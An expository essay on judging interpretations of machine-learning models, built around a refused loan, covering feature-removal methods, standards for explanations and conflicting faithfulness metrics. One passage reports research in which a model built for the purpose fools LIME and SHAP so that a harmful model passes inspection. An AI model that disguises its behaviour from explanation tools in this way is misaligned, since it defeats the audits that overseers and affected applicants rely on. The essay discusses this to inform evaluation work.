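# Judging interpretations of machine-learning models: what makes one good, and when a model is good enough

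## What does an analyst have to judge when examining a model's decision?

Machine-learning interpretability is the study of how people can understand models fitted to data. A bank or hospital that uses such a model gets an output for each case, such as an estimate of risk, but usually no reason for it. Researchers have developed many methods for producing reasons after the fact, and a smaller literature covers how to tell whether those reasons are any good. Some of the interest is legal. *Visual Analytics for Explainable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Chatzimparmpas, 2025) holds that European data-protection law and the EU's AI Act oblige those who automate decisions to explain the logic behind them, and gives the refusal of a loan as a case where the reasons should be clear. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), which presents a framework for describing how explanations come about, makes the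 more guarded claim that the duties depend on the application and that the two laws do not demand the same kind of explanation for every output.

### A refused loan

Suppose a lender uses a model to score loan applications. The model uses three features, or facts about each applicant: yearly income, account turnover (the money that passes through the applicant's account each month) and length of credit history. Turnover nearly duplicates income, since for most people the money passing through the account is their pay. One applicant earns $30,000 a year, turns over about $2,500 a month and has two years of credit history. From these values the model computes a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of repayment. The lender approves applications that score 0.5 or more. This one scores 0.40, so the model's decision, meaning its output for this one applicant, is a refusal.

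Suppose the score comes from several hundred small decision trees. Each tree applies a few threshold tests to the application (is income above $35,000, is the history longer than three years) and produces an estimate, and the model averages the estimates. Because income and turnover carry almost the same information, whether a tree tests one or the other is more or less an accident of training. This hardly affects the score, but it makes it difficult to say how much income counted.

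### What it means to remove a feature

A natural way to find out how much a feature counted is to remove it and see how the score changes. The trees cannot score an application with a missing value, so something has to replace the income. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 explanation methods, including the widely used LIME and SHAP, work by removing features. On their account, the methods differ in how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they measure (the score for one applicant, say, or the error over a whole dataset), and how they summarise the results for a person to read.

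The simplest way to remove a feature is to replace its value with a reference value. If the applicant earns $30,000 and the median applicant earns $38,000, the analyst compares the model's scores at those two incomes, keeping turnover and history the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, lists the usual references: all zeros, the population average, and draws from the training data. The choice matters because this applicant's income counts against the application when compared with the median, but in its favour when compared with zero.

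There is a further difficulty, which comes from the near-duplicate. An applicant with a median income and a turnover of only $2,500 a month is someone who hardly occurs in the lender's records, and the model's score for such a person is guesswork. One can instead average the score over the incomes that applicants with this turnover and this history really have. Write *f* for the model, *x* for the applicant's values and *S* for the set of features that stay in place. The two ways of removing the rest are then

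- by reference: the average of *f*(*x* on *S*, reference values elsewhere);
- by condition: the average of *f*(*X*) over applicants *X* who match *x* on *S*.

Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are independent of one another, and income and turnover are strongly dependent. Removing income by condition barely changes the score, since people who turn over $2,500 a month earn about $30,000 a year anyway, and removing turnover by condition barely changes it for the same reason. Each gets a number near zero, even if together they lower the score more than anything else does, and credit history, which no other feature duplicates, ranks first. PredDiff, one of Covert and colleagues' 26 methods, removes features one at a time in this way. SHAP reduces the effect by averaging a feature's contribution over every combination of the other features being present or absent.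 Income gets credit in the combinations where turnover is missing too, so the two features share the credit.

Covert and colleagues favor conditioning because, they argue, it is the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability, but Sarpong and Commey point out that the conditional averages are hard to estimate. Conditioning also mixes facts about the applicants into what looks like a fact about the model. When SHAP removes features this way, turnover can get credit because it predicts income, even if the model never uses turnover. I don't think either choice is wrong in general, but they answer different questions, and bar charts of the results are seldom labeled to show which one.

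### The forms an explanation takes

A *feature attribution* gives each feature a number for its share in the decision. A *heatmap* shows these numbers as colours laid over the input, which helps little with three features but much more with the words of a letter or the pixels of a scan. A *rationale* names a set of features, such as income and credit history, as the grounds for the decision, without numbers. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, point out that such marking is ambiguous, because the marked features may be a summary that suffices for the decision or only some of the influential evidence, and the marks look the same in both cases.

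A *counterfactual* describes a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision. *DECE* (Cheng, Ming and Qu, 2020) gives the example of a refused borrower who would have got the loan with an income of $40,000 rather than $30,000. Unlike an attribution, a counterfactual can be checked by anyone who runs the changed input through the model. But a decision usually has many counterfactuals, and the one a method returns depends on how it measures the size of a change and which features it may alter.

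Last, a *natural-language explanation* is a sentence, such as "the credit history is too short", produced by a template or a language model. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) distinguishes explaining how a decision was made from justifying it, which only requires giving reasons to think the decision is good. A lender could justify the refusal by pointing to the short history even if no tree had tested it.

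### A screen of linked views

In visual analytics, a person reasons with interactive, linked displays backed by computation. Chatzimparmpas counts 542 published visualisation techniques that aim to increase trust in machine-learning models. Many of the tools link several views on one screen.

The lender's interface could have three panels. The left panel shows the data, with a histogram for each feature and a table of past applications coloured by outcome. The middle panel shows the model's internals, which here are trees, and the path an application takes through each one. The right panel shows the explanations, with a bar for each feature, a counterfactual, and a lock beside each feature that prevents the counterfactual from changing it. Selecting anything in one panel updates the other two.

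Each of these parts exists in working systems, though not always in the same one. In DECE, a user drags across a range in a histogram to highlight the matching cases and their counterfactuals. *Visual Analytics for Explainable Deep Learning* (Choo and Liu, 2018) describes LSTMVis, a tool for networks that process text. The user selects a phrase, and the tool finds the internal units that respond strongly to it and other passages that activate the same units. *explAIner* (Spinner, Schlegel and colleagues, 2019) combines an interactive view of a network's structure with explanation methods such as LIME.

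An analyst clicks on the refused application. The histograms highlight its values, which are low on all three features, and the trees show its paths. The counterfactual panel shows an income of $45,000, with everything else unchanged. The analyst selects incomes near $45,000 in the data panel and finds that those applicants turn over about $3,750 a month and almost none turn over $2,500, so few real applicants resemble the counterfactual. When the analyst locks income and turnover and runs the search again, the panel shows a credit history of five years instead of two. Credit history also ranks first in the bar chart, which this tool computes by removing one feature at a time by condition. Clicking on its bar highlights the trees that test credit history, and in nearly all of them the application falls on the side that counts against approval. The analyst writes down: "The model refused this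 application mainly because the credit history is short."

The analyst's note may be wrong even though everything on the screen was accurate, because the analyst never removed income and turnover together. If removing both had raised the score more than a longer history does, the two together would have been the larger obstacle.

### From the explanation to the interpretation

The bars and the counterfactuals are explanations, which a method produces about the model's behaviour. The analyst's note is an interpretation, a claim about the model that a person draws from those explanations. Usage of the two terms varies considerably. *XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) collects rival and sometimes circular definitions, then draws a similar distinction, in which an explanation describes facts about a model and an interpretation is "the assignment of meaning" to that description.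 Zhong adds that running a method is not yet interpretation, and that there may be two readers, the analyst and the applicant who reads the analyst's account in turn.

An analyst can move quickly from a tool's output to a conclusion about the model, as a published case shows. In *ViCE*, Gomez, Holter and colleagues (2020) demonstrated their counterfactual tool on a homeowner's application for a credit line, which the model scored at 29%, below the 50% cut-off. They had locked one feature, an external risk estimate, from the start because an applicant cannot act on it directly; it also tracked the outcome very closely. The tool's first suggestion relied partly on the time since the last missed payment. They locked the time-based features, got a suggestion that relied on another one, and locked that as well, after which the tool found no more suggestions. They concluded that the model gives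 time-based features a high weight in this decision.

The claim about weights may be true, but the tool searches greedily, one step at a time, and can change at most five features, each by at most five steps. It could therefore find nothing even if a combination of changes outside those limits would have reversed the model's decision. When Gomez and colleagues unlocked the external risk estimate, the tool proposed large changes to that instead. The explanation was that this search, with these features locked, found no reversal. The claim about weights was an interpretation of that result, and it needed more support.

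People can misread an explanation even when it leaves nothing to infer. Schuff and colleagues showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short review sentences with coloured words and asked how important a given word had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The colours were random, so the experiment tested only how people read them. Word length still affected the ratings, with short words tending to get lower ones. Replacing the colours with bar charts removed the effect of word length. Readers may also assume causes that the explanation doesn't mention. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) gives the example of someone who learns which concept mattered to an image model and assumes that the animal's whiskers were the reason.

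*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) also proves a limit on what even a careful reader can infer from attributions. It considers methods, such as SHAP, that are complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the score and the reference score, and linear, meaning that the attribution for a sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. For moderately rich classes of model, these methods may do no better than random guessing when a person uses them to infer how the model behaves, though the theorem does not make every attribution useless. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then testing it by running the model repeatedly. An analyst who wants to know whether more money would have saved the application should raise income and turnover together and look at the score.

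### Three judgements

An analyst examining a model's decision has to judge three things. The first is whether the interpretation is good, which includes at least whether it is accurate about the model (faithfulness) and whether it seems right to people (plausibility). The second is whether they have seen enough of the decision to stop. The analyst has to decide this, because there is always another range to select or another feature to lock on the screen. The third is whether the model is good enough to use. The answers to these questions can easily differ, though it is tempting to infer one from another.

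Suppose the lender's database records a missing credit history as zero years, and the model refuses nearly everyone with a zero. An explanation that attributes the refusal entirely to credit history is then accurate. The analyst can confirm it quickly and has little more to learn about the decision, but the model is unfit for use on anyone whose file is incomplete. Cheng and colleagues describe a similar problem in a scenario with a diabetes model, where the last counterfactuals that contradicted a user's hypothesis all had a blood pressure of zero, probably because of missing entries. They also mention a more serious case, a lending model whose refusals reverse only when the applicant's gender or race changes.

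Suppose the model is sound, and the lender has checked its scores against years of repayments. An analyst runs an attribution with zero as the reference income, sees a low income counting in the applicant's favour, and reports that the model is broken, but the fault is in the choice of reference. Explanations can also be made misleading on purpose. Palacio and colleagues cite work in which a specially built model fools LIME and SHAP, so a harmful model could pass inspection because its explanations look acceptable.

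A correct and well-supported explanation of why a model refused one loan applicant doesn't show how it will treat other applicants. The lender's repayment records may be good grounds for using the model even when nobody can tell an applicant why they were refused.

An analyst can also reach a good interpretation without having looked for long enough. A second analyst might glance at the applicant's income, say the model rejected the application because of money, and stop there. If income and turnover together were the larger obstacle, this analyst is right and the careful one is wrong, even though the second analyst saw nothing that could have exposed a mistake.

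## What can it mean to call an interpretation good?

The careful analyst blamed the refusal on the short credit history, while the hasty one blamed it on money. Deciding which interpretation is better requires a standard, and researchers have not agreed on one. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) found that papers often called models interpretable without defining the word, and concluded that it stands for several distinct ideas. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018), a survey of visual tools for neural networks, still found no agreed definition and noted that this makes interpretations hard to assess.

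Many researchers have judged interpretations without a standard. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 300 papers that introduce an explanation method. One in three evaluated the method only with a few examples that look convincing, and one in five evaluated it with users.

### Five standards

Suppose the careful analyst now removes income and turnover together, by averaging the model's score over applicants who share only the applicant's two-year credit history. The score rises from 0.40 to 0.55. Removing credit history instead raises it only to 0.47, so income and turnover together were the larger obstacle after all.

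On *faithfulness*, or accuracy about the model's behaviour, the hasty note wins. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, word it more strictly, as accuracy about the model's true reasoning process. They add that nobody has a standard definition of such a process, and that the existing tests rely on three assumptions:

- two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way;
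- a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar;
- some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently.

The lender's near-duplicate features, income and turnover, undermine two of these assumptions. Suppose one model tests income but not turnover, and another tests turnover but not income. They make almost the same decisions on real applicants. Under the first assumption, a method that explains the two models differently is unfaithful, even though they do use different features. The third assumption fails because the effect of removing income depends on whether turnover is still there.

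To test *plausibility*, the lender could show both notes to its loan officers and ask which one convinces them. A short credit history is a familiar reason for refusing credit, so they might well choose the unfaithful note. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of automatic measures, that when an explanation looks odd, the reader cannot tell whether the explanation method has failed or the model is flawed.

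*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes three versions of *simplicity*: the number of entities in the explanation, the length of its description in bits, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. The three can rank the same explanations differently. The number of entities also depends on how they are divided, since "money" is one entity, or two if income and turnover count separately.

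*Stability* means that the explanation changes little when the input changes little. An applicant who earns $30,200 should get nearly the same bars as one who earns $30,000. Dembinsky and colleagues distinguish this from whether a method gives the same explanation when run twice on the same input. Lipton warns that heatmaps may be unstable, since changing one pixel can produce a very different map.

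*Usefulness* is how much an explanation helps someone with a task, so it can't be assessed until someone names the task. The applicant wants to know what to change, a loan officer whether to overrule the refusal, and an auditor whether the model discriminates. The applicant can learn from "Because of money" roughly what to change, but not by how much.

### Where the standards conflict

The credit-history note is plausible but not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give a more serious example, in which a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model works. They think this may be the worst case, because the judge believes the explanation and acts on it.

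Faithfulness conflicts with simplicity too. The lender could show the applicant the full path of the application through several hundred trees. This would reproduce the score exactly, but almost nobody could follow it. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) note in *Explaining Explanations* that listing a neural network's parameters and operations always gives a complete account of this kind. But ResNet, a common image classifier, performs about ten billion operations on a single image. They would judge a method across its whole range of explanations, from the simplest to the most complete. They also consider it unethical to offer a simplified description to increase trust when users cannot understand its limits.

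Suppose many of the trees test whether income is above $35,000. Applicants on $34,900 and $35,100 are nearly identical, but their scores may differ sharply. Stability then conflicts with faithfulness, because an explanation that stayed the same for both would miss the reason for the difference. Jacovi and Goldberg avoid this case when they spell out the second assumption, by requiring similar explanations only where the outputs are also similar. But the conflict can remain, since two similar applicants may also reach similar scores through different trees.

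An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its answers with heatmaps over text. It highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users trust the content-word maps because they look better, and so make better decisions, even though every map misrepresents what the model used.

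The remaining standards conflict among themselves. "Income" is a very simple reason for refusing a loan, but a loan officer may find it too little to go on. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) suggests that specialists may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one. A method that gave "short credit history" as the reason for every refusal would be perfectly stable, but the reason would seem absurd to an applicant with twenty years of credit. Plausibility can also work against usefulness. If the database records a missing history as zero years, "short credit history" sounds so natural that the officer lets the refusal stand, whereas a stranger reason might have prompted the officer to check the file.

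A simple explanation that names only the top feature is less stable. Income and turnover are nearly tied, so a difference of a few dollars can change which ranks first, while a longer list containing both would hardly change. Simplicity also makes an explanation less useful when the applicant learns that money was the problem but not how much more would be enough. Stability can reduce usefulness too. An applicant on $34,900 would benefit from knowing that another $100 would put them over a threshold, but a stable explanation, smoothed over similar applicants, would leave that out.

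### What people want explanations for

Lipton argues that people want interpretability when a model's measured accuracy leaves out something that matters in use. He separates five aims: trust, learning about causes, confidence that the model will work in new conditions, information for a human decision-maker, and fairness. An explanation that serves one aim may do nothing for another, or may harm it. In Lipton's credit-scoring example, borrowers can improve their rating by requesting larger credit lines while spending the same amount, which doesn't change their ability to repay. An explanation that shows borrowers which factors to change is useful to them, but may make the score less useful to the lender. Lipton asks anyone who explains a model after the fact to state an objective and give evidence that the explanation achieves it.

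*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller's review of the social sciences, starts from how people explain things to one another. Miller argues that explanations are contrastive, because people ask why one thing happened rather than another. They are selected, because people choose one or two causes out of many, with some bias. And they are social, because the speaker fits them to what the listener already believes.

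The right explanation for the loan refusal depends on whom the applicant is compared with. Suppose the applicant asks, "Why was I refused when my neighbour got the loan?", and the neighbour has the same income and turnover but ten years of credit history. They differ only in credit history, so the careful analyst's reason is the right answer. Money was the larger obstacle when the applicant was compared with applicants in general. A person therefore cannot check whether an interpretation is faithful without knowing which contrast it is about, and neither analyst wrote that down.

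Miller's findings favour explanations that people will accept, while Jacovi and Goldberg worry about that acceptance. The two positions are compatible if we measure acceptance and faithfulness separately. Jacovi and Goldberg say a test of faithfulness should not use human ratings of the explanation, human-written correct answers about what the model ought to have used, or scores for how well users perform with the explanation's help. Each of these brings in people's expectations, which a model that reasons badly will violate even when the explanation of it is accurate.

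Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how close they come to real use.

- *Application-grounded* evaluation puts real users on the real task. Loan officers would review actual refusals with and without the explanations, and the lender would count the wrong refusals they catch.
- *Human-grounded* evaluation keeps people but simplifies the task. Laypeople might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input (forward simulation), or work out what change to the input would reverse the output.
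- *Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses no people. A formula stands in for quality, such as the number of features in the explanation.

Each level costs less than the one before it but gives less direct evidence. A low feature count shows that an explanation is good only if someone has already shown that people do better with fewer features. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore consider the formulas most appropriate after experiments with people have validated them. They also want the level of evaluation to match the claim. For example, a lender that says its explanations help officers catch errors needs to include officers in its study.

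### Virtues that point to the truth

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take their standards from the philosophy of science. They work in mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the causal mechanisms inside neural networks. They start from two research groups' explanations of how the same model performs the same algorithmic task. Both seemed valid, but the mechanisms were inconsistent with each other.

Their framework has two stages. An explanation must first be valid, which means that it concerns the model itself, refers to real entities inside it, traces a causal chain step by step, and makes predictions that could turn out false. Valid explanations then compete on virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. If *E* is the explanation, three of the virtues are

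- accuracy: P(*x*<sub>T</sub> | *E*), the probability that *E* gives to the data it was fitted to;
- fruitfulness: P(*x*<sub>I</sub> | *E*), the probability that *E* gives to data nobody had seen when making it;
- being hard to vary: *E* is at a local maximum of log P(*x*<sub>T</sub> | *E*) − *k*(*E*), where *k* measures complexity.

Suppose *E* is "the model refuses when income is under $35,000 and credit history is under three years". *E* is accurate if it fits the decisions the analyst has already seen, and fruitful if it also fits next month's decisions. If adding the exception "unless turnover is above $3,500" improves the fit by more than it increases complexity, the original rule was not hard to vary, and the analyst should prefer the amended one.

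Neither analyst's note would reach this competition, because neither traces any steps through the trees. That requirement seems too strict for a lender, who may only want to know how the score responds to income. The order of the stages is still attractive, because elegance cannot make up for an explanation being impossible to refute.

Simplicity is a more doubtful criterion. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count it among the signs of truth, but grant that it may trade off against accuracy and that how to measure it is an open question. There is a long tradition of expecting the laws of physics to be simple. The lender's trees, however, were shaped largely by accidents of training, so there is little reason to expect a true account of them to be short. A short explanation may still be better for the applicant, who has to read it.

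### How reviews classify the measures

Nauta and colleagues sort evaluation practice by twelve properties. Dembinsky and colleagues use seven; they collected measures from 362 publications and merged them into 41 groups. Most of these properties, and some of the virtues, correspond to the five standards.

| Standard | Nauta and colleagues | Dembinsky and colleagues | Ayonrinde and Jaburi |
|---|---|---|---|
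| Faithfulness | correctness, completeness | fidelity | accuracy |
| Plausibility | coherence, contrastivity | plausibility | no direct counterpart |
| Simplicity | compactness, covariate complexity | parsimony | simplicity, in three versions |
| Stability | continuity, consistency | continuity, consistency | no direct counterpart |
| Usefulness | context (relevance to the user) | no direct counterpart | part of fruitfulness |

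Nauta and colleagues' other three properties are composition (the format of the explanation), confidence (whether it comes with a measure of certainty) and controllability (how far a user can interact with it). Dembinsky and colleagues add coverage (whether every decision gets an explanation) and efficiency (computing time and the range of models a method can handle). They drop controllability, partly because the only measure of it they found requires a user, and their review covers only automatic measures. On the lender's screen, the locks beside the features provide controllability.

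Researchers have given these properties very uneven attention. Of the 41 groups, 18 measure fidelity directly and 12 plausibility, while only one measures efficiency. Dembinsky and colleagues caution that the number of measures for a property is little indication of how well any of them works. They also find that few measures come with a threshold or benchmark for a good score, so an analyst may learn that an explanation scores 0.7 for fidelity and be unable to tell if that is enough. They advise comparing the score with that of a naive or random explanation, which can show that the method does better than nothing.

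A measure is also less informative when the explanation method already optimizes for it. Counterfactual methods often search for the smallest plausible change, so a high score for size and plausibility is hardly independent evidence that the explanation is good.

### Is quality relative to a purpose?

Some researchers combine several scores into one with a weighted sum or a harmonic mean, though Dembinsky and colleagues find no consensus on how to do it. One could argue, drawing on Lipton and on Doshi-Velez and Kim, that no such number can express quality in general, though neither work makes the argument in this form.

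1. People want explanations of the same model for different purposes. The applicant wants to get a loan, and the auditor wants to find discrimination.
2. These purposes call for different properties. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect needs to vary with the time available, the user's expertise, and whether the question concerns one decision or the whole model. An auditor may spend hours on an explanation that an applicant would give up on.
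3. The properties conflict, so often no available explanation is best on all of them.
4. Only the purpose settles how much of one property to give up for another.
5. So two purposes can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, and no single number can agree with both.

Combining an explanation's scores into one number requires choosing how much weight to give each quality, and that choice can change which explanation ranks higher. Suppose explanation A scores 0.9 for faithfulness and 0.3 for simplicity, and explanation B scores 0.6 and 0.8. An auditor who gives faithfulness a weight of 0.8 and simplicity 0.2 gets 0.78 for A and 0.64 for B. An applicant who uses weights of 0.4 and 0.6 gets 0.54 for A and 0.72 for B.

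The argument depends mostly on premise 4. Someone who thinks that explanations exist only to convey the truth about a model could reject it and let faithfulness decide every conflict. That person would have to prefer the printout of several hundred trees to anything an applicant could read. Even if premise 4 holds, an explanation that is better on every standard is better for every purpose that draws on those standards, and the premises don't rule out a good numerical score for a single, stated purpose.

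One could reply that nearly every purpose requires faithfulness, so it could serve as a minimum even if the other criteria depend on the purpose. Dembinsky and colleagues call fidelity the foundation of evaluation, since without it an explanation could be completely arbitrary. The applicant who acts on a false reason wastes effort, and the auditor who believes a false reason may clear a model that discriminates. The heatmaps that highlight punctuation help users despite being false, but only by signalling when the model is likely to be wrong. A warning light would do the same without making any claim about the model's reasons. Someone who uses the heatmaps this way isn't using them as explanations, so they aren't a counterexample.

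The reply seems right, but the minimum is hard to state without knowing what the explanation is for. Jacovi and Goldberg consider strict faithfulness practically unattainable, because an explanation approximates the model and so loses information. They call for a way to say when a method is *sufficiently* faithful to be useful in practice, perhaps for one type of task or one region of inputs. How much faithfulness is enough depends on what the reader will do with the explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues likewise allow that some uses may call for weighting their seven properties differently or ignoring some of them.

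A refused loan applicant deciding whether to wait three years or look for better-paid work needs to know which change would reverse their own refusal. The explanation can serve that purpose even if it is wrong about every other applicant. An auditor using the same explanation to judge how the lender treats people with short credit histories would need it to be right about all of them.

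## Do the numerical scores of faithfulness agree?

Anyone who wants explanations to meet a minimum level of faithfulness has to measure it. Most of the proposed measures remove some features, run the model again and check whether its score changes as the explanation implies it should. They differ in which features they remove and in which changes count in the explanation's favour, and these differences can reverse a ranking.

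The applicant in the earlier sections fell fairly close to the cut-off, so this example uses one whom the lender refuses by a wide margin. A stands for income, B for turnover and C for credit history, and the score now measures the model's support for refusal, from 0 to 1. The lender removes features by conditioning, which means averaging the score over applicants who match this one on the remaining features.

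| Features kept | Refusal score |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.9 |
| A and C, or B and C | 0.9 |
| A and B | 0.8 |
| A alone, or B alone | 0.8 |
| C alone | 0.3 |
| none | 0.1 |

Income and turnover can stand in for each other, so losing income alone changes nothing. Losing both brings the score down to 0.3.

### Scoring a rationale

A rationale names features without numbers, so one can test it by keeping only those features or by removing only those. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that process text, proposed a measure for each. If *s*(*x*) is the score for the full input and *R* is the rationale, then

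- sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with only *R* kept);
- comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with *R* removed).

If the rationale contains what the model needed, keeping only the rationale should hardly lower the model's score, so a low sufficiency score is better. A high comprehensiveness score is better because removing a rationale the model relied on should lower the model's score a lot.

The rationale "income" has a sufficiency of 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 and a comprehensiveness of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. The rationale "credit history" has a sufficiency of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and a comprehensiveness of 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. Income is therefore better on sufficiency, and credit history on comprehensiveness. Both results are correct, because income alone is nearly enough to produce the refusal, but the model doesn't need income as long as it has turnover.

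Allowing two features doesn't remove the conflict. "Income and turnover" scores 0.1 for sufficiency and 0.6 for comprehensiveness, while "income and credit history" scores 0 and 0.1, so each is again better on one measure. A rationale that includes all three features scores 0 and 0.8, which no other rationale can beat, but it is uninformative. The scores are therefore only comparable between rationales of similar length. When an explanation gives every word a number, DeYoung and colleagues either keep only the top words, up to the average length of the rationales that people marked, or average the results over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words.

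In DeYoung and colleagues' own results, two measures disagree on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the model judges how one sentence bears on the other. They ranked words by the network's attention weights, which govern how much each word contributes to later steps. This ranking was slightly better than a random one on comprehensiveness (0.105 against 0.081, where higher is better) but worse on sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487, where lower is better). LIME was best on both, with a comprehensiveness of 0.437 and a sufficiency of 0.389, so the measures can agree when one explanation is much better than the rest. DeYoung and colleagues say that how to measure faithfulness is an open question, and they decline to favor any one of their metrics.

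### Scoring an attribution

The numbers in an attribution matter as well as the choice of features. The *Shapley value* of a feature, which SHAP estimates, is the change in the score when that feature is added, averaged over every order in which the features can be added one at a time. Three features have six orders. Income adds 0.7 in the two orders where it comes first, 0.6 in the one where it comes after credit history but before turnover, and nothing in the three where it comes after turnover. Its Shapley value is (0.7 + 0.7 + 0.6) / 6 = 0.33. The value for turnover is also 0.33, and the value for credit history is 0.13. The three values add up to 0.8, the difference between the full score and the score with no features.

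But removing income alone doesn't change the score. A simpler attribution would give each feature the drop in score when only that feature is removed. Income and turnover would each get 0, and credit history would get 0.1. The two attributions rank the features in opposite orders.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat an attribution as a prediction. Let *I* be a change to the input, drawn at random from changes that someone has declared meaningful, and let φ be the list of attributions. Multiplying each attribution by the change in its feature and adding up the results (φ·*I*) predicts how far the score will fall. *Infidelity* is the average squared error of that prediction:

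infidelity = E[(φ·*I* − (*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)))²]

A lower value is better. In the loan example, we can code a feature as 1 when present and 0 when missing, so the prediction is the sum of the removed features' attributions.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, ask for less. They remove many sets *S* of the same size and measure the *faithfulness correlation*, which is the correlation between the total attribution of the removed features and the fall in the score:

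faithfulness correlation = Corr(sum of φ over *S*, *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with *S* removed))

Multiplying every attribution by ten doesn't change this correlation but can make the infidelity much worse. The correlation ignores scale on the reasoning that an attribution can be useful if larger totals go with larger effects, even when the amounts are wrong.

| Measure | Shapley values | One-at-a-time falls |
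|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, removing one feature | 0.07 | 0 |
| Infidelity, removing all three | 0 | 0.49 |
| Correlation, sets of one feature | −1 | +1 |
| Correlation, sets of two features | +1 | −1 |

Each measure reverses its own ranking of the two attributions when the size of the removal changes. The correlations are so extreme because there are only three sets of each size and two of them always tie. The calculation uses every set, so there is no sampling error. Bhatt and colleagues usually have to sample, because a long input has too many sets to try, and they warn that the estimate may be inaccurate.

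Yeh and colleagues prove that several well-known methods each give the attribution with the lowest possible infidelity for a different kind of change to the input. Shapley values are optimal for a particular distribution over sets of features, removing one feature at a time is optimal for single removals, and the model's gradient is optimal in the limit of tiny changes. So when researchers compare these methods by infidelity, their choice of changes largely determines which method scores best.

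### Insertion and deletion curves

Two further measures use only the order of a heatmap's values, which often matters more than the exact numbers. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced them in 2018 for image models. *Insertion* starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores pixels from most to least important, recording the model's score at each step. *Deletion* starts from the full image and sets pixels to zero in the same order. A good ranking should make the score rise quickly during insertion and fall quickly during deletion, so a larger area under the insertion curve and a smaller area under the deletion curve are better.

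Suppose one explanation of the refusal ranks the features in the order income, turnover, credit history. As they are inserted, the score goes from 0.1 to 0.8, stays at 0.8, then reaches 0.9, which gives an area of 0.70 if the steps are equally wide. As they are deleted, the score stays at 0.9, then falls to 0.3 and 0.1, which gives an area of 0.57. Another explanation puts credit history second and turnover last. Its insertion area is 0.73, which is better, because turnover adds nothing once income is back. Its deletion area is also 0.73, which is worse, because the score stays high until turnover is removed. A near-duplicate should therefore be ranked late to do well on insertion but early to do well on deletion.

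### Inputs the model has never seen

The measures usually replace a feature with a reference value, delete a word or grey out part of an image, and the result may be unlike anything in the training data. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) points out that the score may then change because the input is strange rather than because the feature is gone. The lender's table avoids this problem by averaging over real applicants.

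Suppose half of the lender's trees test income and the other half test turnover. If the analyst replaces the applicant's low income with that of a typical approved applicant and leaves turnover alone, the output changes only in the trees that test income. The score might then fall from 0.9 to about 0.6, so the comprehensiveness of "income" rises from 0 to 0.3. If the scores for credit history stay about the same, income now ranks above it on both measures. The measures agree only because of the model's scores for people with a good income and a very low turnover, who are very rare.

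In *DocXEval*, a benchmark for models that read forms, receipts and other documents, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) try to choose replacement values that cause as little of this trouble as possible. They replace a random 10, 25, 40 or 80% of an input's parts with each candidate value and keep the candidate that harms the model's performance least. They reason that every candidate removes information, so any additional harm probably comes from unfamiliarity. That is sensible if the candidates remove about the same amount of information, but a replacement could also do little harm because it leaves much of the information in place.

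*Remove and retrain*, or ROAR, handles the problem differently. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) use an explanation method to rank the features, remove the same share of top-ranked features from each example, and train a new model on what is left. If the new model's accuracy drops sharply, the method has found informative features. Because the new model is trained on altered inputs, they are no longer unfamiliar to it at test time. The procedure trains five models for each method at each level of removal, so comparing four methods at five levels takes 100 models.

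Retraining also changes what the test measures. Suppose the lender's model uses income but not turnover, and an explanation correctly puts income first. When the analyst removes income from the records and retrains, the new model uses turnover instead and is just as accurate. ROAR then gives the correct explanation no credit. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when features are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. As *GANMEX* (2020) points out, ROAR reveals more about whether a method finds the key features of a dataset than about one particular model. That may suit someone studying the causes of default, but the applicant wants to know about the model that made the decision.

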